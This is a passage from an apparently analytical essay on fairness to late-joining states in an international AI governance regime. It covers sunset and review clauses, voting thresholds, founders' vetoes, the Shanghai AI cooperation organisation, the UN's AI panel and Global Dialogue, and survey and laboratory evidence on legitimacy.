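A review clause requires members to reconsider the terms by a certain date, but the old terms continue if they cannot agree. A sunset clause ends the terms on that date unless members renew them. The difference matters a lot to a newcomer with few votes, because founders who like the current terms can refuse to change them at a review but need enough votes to renew them under a sunset clause. If renewal must be unanimous, even the smallest member can ask for something in return for its vote. Intelsat's interim terms worked like a review clause, which let the United States keep its majority for three extra years.

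Expiry dates create uncertainty. Suppose a state must spend 200 to move its AI chips into monitored buildings, and then gains 25 a year from the regime. If the regime is sure to last ten years, the state comes out 50 ahead. If the regime expires after five years and members renew it for another five with probability *q*, the state's expected net gain is 125 + 125*q* − 200, so it should spend the money only if it thinks renewal is more than 60% likely. Finke adds that companies expecting a limit to lapse would use the last years to prepare, perhaps forcing members to tighten the limit to compensate. Anyone who wanted to end the limit would also know exactly when to lobby.

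Founders could reduce this drawback by putting an expiry date on the voting shares but not the safety limits. Members could then invest in inspections knowing that the limits would continue, and a newcomer would know that its small share of the votes was temporary. The treaty would still need a fallback if members could not agree on new shares. If the fallback were one vote each, the largest members would have a strong reason to offer reasonable terms. If the old shares stayed in force, the sunset clause would work like a review clause.

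### Few committed members or many

Founders could avoid some later revisions by choosing their first members carefully. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that regimes tend to end up with stronger rules if they start with a few committed states and admit others later than if they start large. European integration is the usual example. In 1957, six countries accepted a degree of integration that others in western Europe would have refused, and most of the others joined later.

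Suppose eleven states must share one pollution limit. State 1 wants a limit of 1, the strictest, state 2 wants 2, and so on up to state 11. Members start with a loose limit and change it one step at a time, whenever enough of them want to.

| Who founds the regime | Final limit under simple majority | Final limit under two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| The five strictest states, with no later members | 3 | 4 |
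| All eleven states | 6 | 8 |
| The five strictest states, and the other six join later | 6 | 4 |

Under a two-thirds rule, the order of entry matters a great deal. Five founders tighten the limit to 4. Once all eleven states belong, seven would like to loosen it, but they need eight votes. Under a simple majority, the founders gain nothing by starting early, because the newcomers help loosen the limit to 6. Starting small therefore produces stricter rules in this example only if the rules are hard to change, or if the founders wait to admit each newcomer until it agrees with them. The example also assumes that reluctant states will join a regime whose limit they dislike.

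Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, objected that most treaties do not impose one limit on everyone. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, left countries with different emission levels. If each member can have its own limit, two keen states have no reason to pollute more when a reluctant third joins, because the third wants a loose limit only for itself.

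In Gilligan's model, one state proposes limits for all, and every invited state must accept. In his example, four states would each emit 1 unit if left alone, and a fifth, reluctant state would emit 2.

| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty without the reluctant state | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposing state | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the three other keen states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
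| The reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Including the reluctant state makes three of the others cut more, because they benefit from its reduction and accept stricter limits in return. The reluctant state, however, would be better off outside, where it would benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. It joins in Gilligan's model only because he assumes that a single refusal stops the whole treaty. Few real treaties work that way, and he acknowledges this limitation. He also accepts that the trade-off remains where members need a single policy, such as a common currency or external tariff.

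Trade offers some evidence against Gilligan. He cites the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, as a regime whose founders invited states widely without worrying about depth. But *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a later statistical study, found that both organisations increased trade most when they had the fewest members. This does not quite refute Gilligan, because later members may have accepted weaker duties, which would lower the average effect even if no founder had loosened its own.

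Whether an AI regime can set different terms for different members depends on the rule. Members could easily accept different fees, reporting dates or transition periods, and varying these need not weaken a regime with broad membership. A cap on training is harder to vary. Every country's pollution cut helps because pollution adds up, but one uncontrolled superintelligence could endanger everyone, wherever a developer trained it. If China's limit were ten times the American one, the United States would gain little safety from keeping to its own.

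### How far exclusion explains the Shanghai organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization resembles the AIIB in having a Chinese founder, an Asian headquarters and a list of founding members. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) presents it as an attempt to shape global technology governance outside the UN system. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi describes it as an answer to the call of the Global South. At the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

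Exclusion is part of the background. China does not belong to the G7 or the OECD and took no part in the Council of Europe talks. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Many of the African and Asian members had no seat in any Western-led group on AI.

Several members of the Shanghai organisation also had a role in other AI governance initiatives. Brazil adheres to the OECD's AI Principles. Kenya was a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched in 2024. Serbia had a vote in the Council of Europe talks, and Georgia signed the resulting convention on the day it opened. China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and endorsed the New Delhi declaration in 2026. India missed the launch of Pax Silica and responded by joining it later, rather than joining the Shanghai organisation.

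Exclusion from meetings also does little to explain why China wanted a new organisation. In 2025 the UN set up a dialogue on AI governance open to all its members, and China could have relied on that if it had only wanted everyone to have a seat. A body in Shanghai gives it more influence over the agenda and staff. China may also want foreign users for its technology, and it has promised developing countries 5,000 training places. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) treats the American controls on chip exports, which tightened from 2019, as the main context for Xi's remarks. Those controls are a form of exclusion, but more votes in a Western-led group would not have ended them.

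The comparison with the IMF is therefore weak. At the IMF, China had been promised a reform that another country delayed, whereas no Western-led AI group had promised China a larger role. Exclusion is probably a better explanation for why some poorer countries welcomed an alternative than for why China offered one. Even for those countries, membership is only modest evidence that exclusion mattered, since joining seems to require little and does not stop them from joining other groups.

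Opening the Western-led groups to more countries might win over some of these members, but it would do little to secure limits on frontier AI, which depend mainly on whether the United States and China can accept the same limit. Adding Laos or Cameroon to such an agreement would not require the United States or China to loosen it, unless the new members also received enough votes to change it.

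## Whether late joiners are treated fairly

If the United States and China agreed on a limit for frontier AI that no later member could loosen, it might make everyone safer, but newcomers could still object that they had no part in setting it. Founders and newcomers both have serious arguments, many of which governments have made openly at the United Nations.

### The founders' case

Founders commit resources to a regime before anyone knows whether it will work, and they carry most of the obligations at the start. A training limit would stop American and Chinese companies from building models they could otherwise have within a year, while a country with no frontier developer would give up nothing it has now. If members' influence should depend on how much they give up, founders should have more than late joiners.

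They also need to know that the rules will last. A government that holds back its own companies takes a large risk if newcomers can later relax the limit to attract data centres or catch up. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has 134 members. If every UN member joined an AI regime with one vote each, the bloc could pass a proposal that needed two-thirds on its own. Its members often disagree, but a founder could hardly rely on those disagreements to protect the limit.

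The hardest argument to answer is that the strongest states may otherwise stay out. An American diplomat told the General Assembly in February 2026 that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She said Washington would work with like-minded nations instead. At a Pax Silica summit in June, another American official urged partnerships among free-market economies rather than a global framework, IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports.

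These officials were rejecting UN governance of AI altogether, not asking for a veto within it. But a government that objects this strongly to a UN panel of scientists would probably not accept equal votes on a training limit. A poor country might then be safer under an unequal regime that included the United States than under an equal one without it. MacAskill uses similar reasoning to support his "Intelsat for AGI", though he admits that its founders would not represent most of the world's people.

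### The newcomers' case

Newcomers reply that people who have to live with AI should have a say in its rules. In February 2026 Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (2026) and China, called for international rules giving developing countries "full inclusion" in deciding how AI is governed. The UN's press account gives the phrase as "fair inclusion", a weaker demand because founders could argue that a smaller share of the votes is fair. In Geneva that July, the Group of 77 (2026) said that governance cannot succeed if only the countries with the greatest technological capabilities shape it. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) makes the same point about "a handful of large economies".

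Countries often join late for reasons they did not choose. More than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, according to UN figures cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Algeria's foreign minister said that colonisation had made Africa miss the industrial and information revolutions. He said the continent has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Sierra Leone's foreign minister recalled what earlier inventions, including slave ships and gunpowder, had done to Africans. Both speeches are in the UN transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

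If founders gave permanent privileges to states that had a frontier developer by a certain date, they would divide members into two legal classes, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Companies that enter late can have a similar complaint of unfairness, because fixed compliance costs are a heavier burden on small developers.

Founders can answer that nobody forces a state to join, but how much its consent is worth depends on what happens if it refuses. Suppose a country gains 20 units of benefit a year from AI, using imported chips. A group of states then forms a regime and stops selling chips to non-members. The country would now gain only 5 if it stayed out, and 12 if it joined and accepted inspections and limits. If it joins, we can conclude only that it prefers 12 to 5, and it would still rather have the 20 it had before the regime existed.

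That comparison leaves out the danger the regime is meant to prevent. Suppose that without the regime there were some chance each year of an AI catastrophe, and that the regime removed it. If a catastrophe would only wipe out the country's gain of 20, the country would be better off under the regime if the chance exceeded 40%. If a catastrophe would also kill people and destroy property, a further loss of 180, a chance above 4% would be enough. A newcomer can therefore benefit a great deal from a regime it had no real choice about joining. Even then, the founders might have been able to offer it more than 12.

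The difference between representing governments and representing people also weakens the newcomers' case. With one vote per state, the 97 least populous UN members hold a majority with less than 5% of the world's people. A government's seat also doesn't guarantee that anyone will speak for its citizens. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights in the Group of 77's Geneva statement, although Uruguay, which delivered it, did refer to them in its own statement.

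Governments notice unfairness most easily where they are outnumbered. Russia told the Security Council that Western states were overrepresented on the Council, but did not mention its own permanent seat. China joins the Group of 77 in calling for wider participation, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make it one of only two governments with a veto.

### The universal alternative

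The UN has tried to give every state a place from the start. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed, without a vote, to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out how both work.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or employer. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the Secretary-General recommended a list. According to IISD (2026), China, Germany and the United States have two experts each, and at least eight come from African countries. Africa's share of the panel is therefore at least 20%, far above its share of world computing capacity and slightly above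 its share of world population.

The Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members recorded no vote. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Paraguay and Tunisia both belong to the Group of 77, so the bloc was not united, even though it had issued a common statement on the subject.

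The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and complained that the selection was not transparent. States could nominate candidates but had to vote on the whole list at once, so Ukraine, which objected to one member, a Russian it linked to a state-owned bank, could only abstain on all 40. Britain supported the panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). So this panel's first members, too, will set some of the rules that their successors inherit.

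The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, while EJIL: Talk! reports nearly 170 countries and more than 4,200 participants. By either count, more than 20 UN members were missing. The Group of 77 had asked for travel support in April, and Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) had warned that meeting in Geneva and New York would create financial and visa barriers. The UN provided no new regular budget for the Dialogue, so it depends on voluntary contributions and existing UN staff.

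The UN gave up nearly all binding force in return for including everyone. The panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive". The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year and ends with a co-chairs' summary, not a negotiated text. Military AI is outside its scope. Chatham House calls the arrangement "mostly powerless", though it thinks the UN could still set useful norms.

UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement reported by the co-chairs: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of them obliges a government to do anything. According to EJIL: Talk!, however, human rights divided the participants, access to technology was the most likely subject for real commitments, and the statements contained very little about a forum that could keep AI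 from becoming a threat to peace.

Even Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, called finding universal agreement among 193 states "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She also said that groups of countries could act before everyone agreed (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). This is close to the founders' argument for starting small.

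The UN's weak powers did not win American support either. If the United States objects to a panel that can only summarise research, weakening a universal body further would probably not persuade it to join.

The arrangement may become stronger. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in May 2027, are to seek "common understandings" among governments. A review expected between October 2027 and August 2028 will then consider whether to continue. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke (2026), a former AI negotiator for the developing countries' bloc, thinks the review could lead to treaty talks or end the effort. If treaty talks began there, countries that other AI regimes admit only as newcomers could help write the text.

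### A founders' veto under three tests

People who call a regime unfair may mean that the procedure was unfair, that the terms are unfair, or that nobody can change the terms. Often only some of these complaints apply to a given regime. China negotiated its own entry to the WTO and accepted heavier duties than the founders had, but several of those duties expired. The European fishing rule of 1970 treated every member alike, but the Six adopted it just before the applicants could vote. Small states took part in the talks that created the Security Council's veto, but 80 years later they still cannot remove it.

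Now suppose that an AI regime's five founders each have a veto over any change to its safety standards.

If the founders adopted this veto among themselves, states that join later had no say in a rule that binds them. Urgency is a fair reason to limit the first talks to a small group, since negotiations among 193 governments could take many years, but it justifies only a provisional veto. The founders could start with one and let the full membership vote on it after, for example, three years. A state that was invited to the first talks and declined has a weaker complaint about being left out.

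The founders' early costs are a poor reason for a veto, because newcomers can repay them in money. If three founders spent 300 on an inspection system and 27 states joined later, each newcomer could pay the founders 10. The founders would get back 270 of their 300, and all 30 members would have paid 10 each. Poorer members could pay less without changing the principle.

The need for assurance is a much better reason for the veto, but it justifies only blocking proposals to loosen a standard. A founder might also block a stricter standard to protect its own companies. A veto over looser standards alone would meet the safety concern.

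Such a veto requires someone to decide which changes loosen a standard. Replacing a limit on training computation with one on perplexity, for example, might be stricter for one developer and looser for another. The members would need an independent technical body to decide doubtful cases, and the founders might not trust it. A standard could also turn out to be too strict, and a one-way veto would then keep a useless burden on everyone, including states trying to catch up.

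The founders might not need individual vetoes. In a regime of five founders and 15 newcomers, a four-fifths threshold for loosening a standard would require 16 votes, so any five members, including the five founders, could block the change together. But the founders would lose this protection as the regime grew. With 30 members, the threshold would be 24 votes, and the 25 newcomers could loosen the standard without any founder's support. A rule letting any five members block such changes would protect the founders at every size, though it would make deadlock more likely.

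If removing the veto requires every founder's consent, the veto can remain after all the reasons for it are gone. A founder might fall far behind in AI and still keep its veto, as Britain and France kept theirs on the UN Security Council after losing their empires. With an expiry date, the founders would have to persuade the other members to renew the veto.

| Rule | Can newcomers alone loosen a standard? | Can one founder block a stricter standard? | How the privilege ends |
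|---|---|---|---|
| Each founder can veto any change | No | Yes | Every founder agrees to end it |
| Each founder can veto only looser standards | No | No | Every founder agrees to end it |
| Any five members can block looser standards | Not if the five founders vote together | No | Founders have no special privilege |
| Each founder can veto looser standards for ten years | Not for ten years | No | It expires unless most newcomers vote to renew it |

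The last two rules are much easier to defend to a newcomer than the first. They may not satisfy the United States or China, each of which would want its own permanent veto. If the regime cannot work without these two countries, granting them vetoes could still be right. But it would be a concession to their power, and the founders should not expect newcomers to consider it fair.

### What people regard as legitimate

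Political scientists call an institution legitimate in the eyes of its audience if that audience believes it has the right to make its rules. This belief may not match how fair the rules are, but it affects whether governments and voters go along with them. Researchers have measured it in several ways, but none of the main studies covers states that join an AI regime late.

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, ran a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world. They varied their descriptions of economic, climate and security organisations and compared how much confidence people had in them. Both procedure and performance mattered, as people cared about democratic and fair decision-making as well as expertise and results. A wider range of qualities affected their views of economic organisations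 than of security or climate ones. Founders who present AI mainly as a security matter may therefore face somewhat less public pressure over procedure, though this is a guess based on other fields.

Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, surveyed about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Each person compared imaginary climate agreements that differed at random in several features, including whether 20, 80 or 160 countries took part. Agreements with more members won more support, as did those that divided costs by familiar principles of fairness, so voters in likely founding states may want newcomers to join. Bechtel and Scheve did not ask how many votes newcomers should have, and people may have preferred wider membership partly because it makes a climate agreement work better.

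Binder and Heupel (2015), in *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, coded what states said about the council in General Assembly debates from 1991 to 2009. Criticism far outweighed praise, and most of it concerned procedure rather than the council's results or its respect for its legal mandate. Some critics wanted seats for themselves, so their speeches are not a neutral measure of what they believed. But the study suggests that complaints about reserved seats and vetoes don't fade as members get used to these rules.

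*Institutions and Behavior* (2010), by Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, tested in a laboratory whether having a vote changes behaviour. Students played a game in which each player gained by cheating the other, but both did better if they both cooperated than if they both cheated. They voted on whether to fine a player who cheated a cooperative partner. In some groups the computer ignored the vote and decided at random. The fine raised cooperation about 40% more when the players had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. Part of the raw difference could have arisen because groups that voted for the fine were more cooperative anyway, but an effect remained after the researchers used the random override to account for this.

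A state that joins a regime whose rules others chose is in some ways like the players whose vote the computer ignored. But unlike them, it can read the rules before joining, and its government has lawyers, budgets and elections to think about. The experiment is a reason to let newcomers vote on some rules soon after they join, even if they would probably vote to keep those rules.

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Esaiasson and colleagues found that people accepted a decision mainly because they liked its outcome, and that a fair procedure helped much less. Their experiments concerned ordinary public decisions, not treaties, but many governments probably behave similarly. A newcomer that receives chips and training might tolerate a founders' veto for years, then challenge it the first time a founder uses it to block something the newcomer badly wants.
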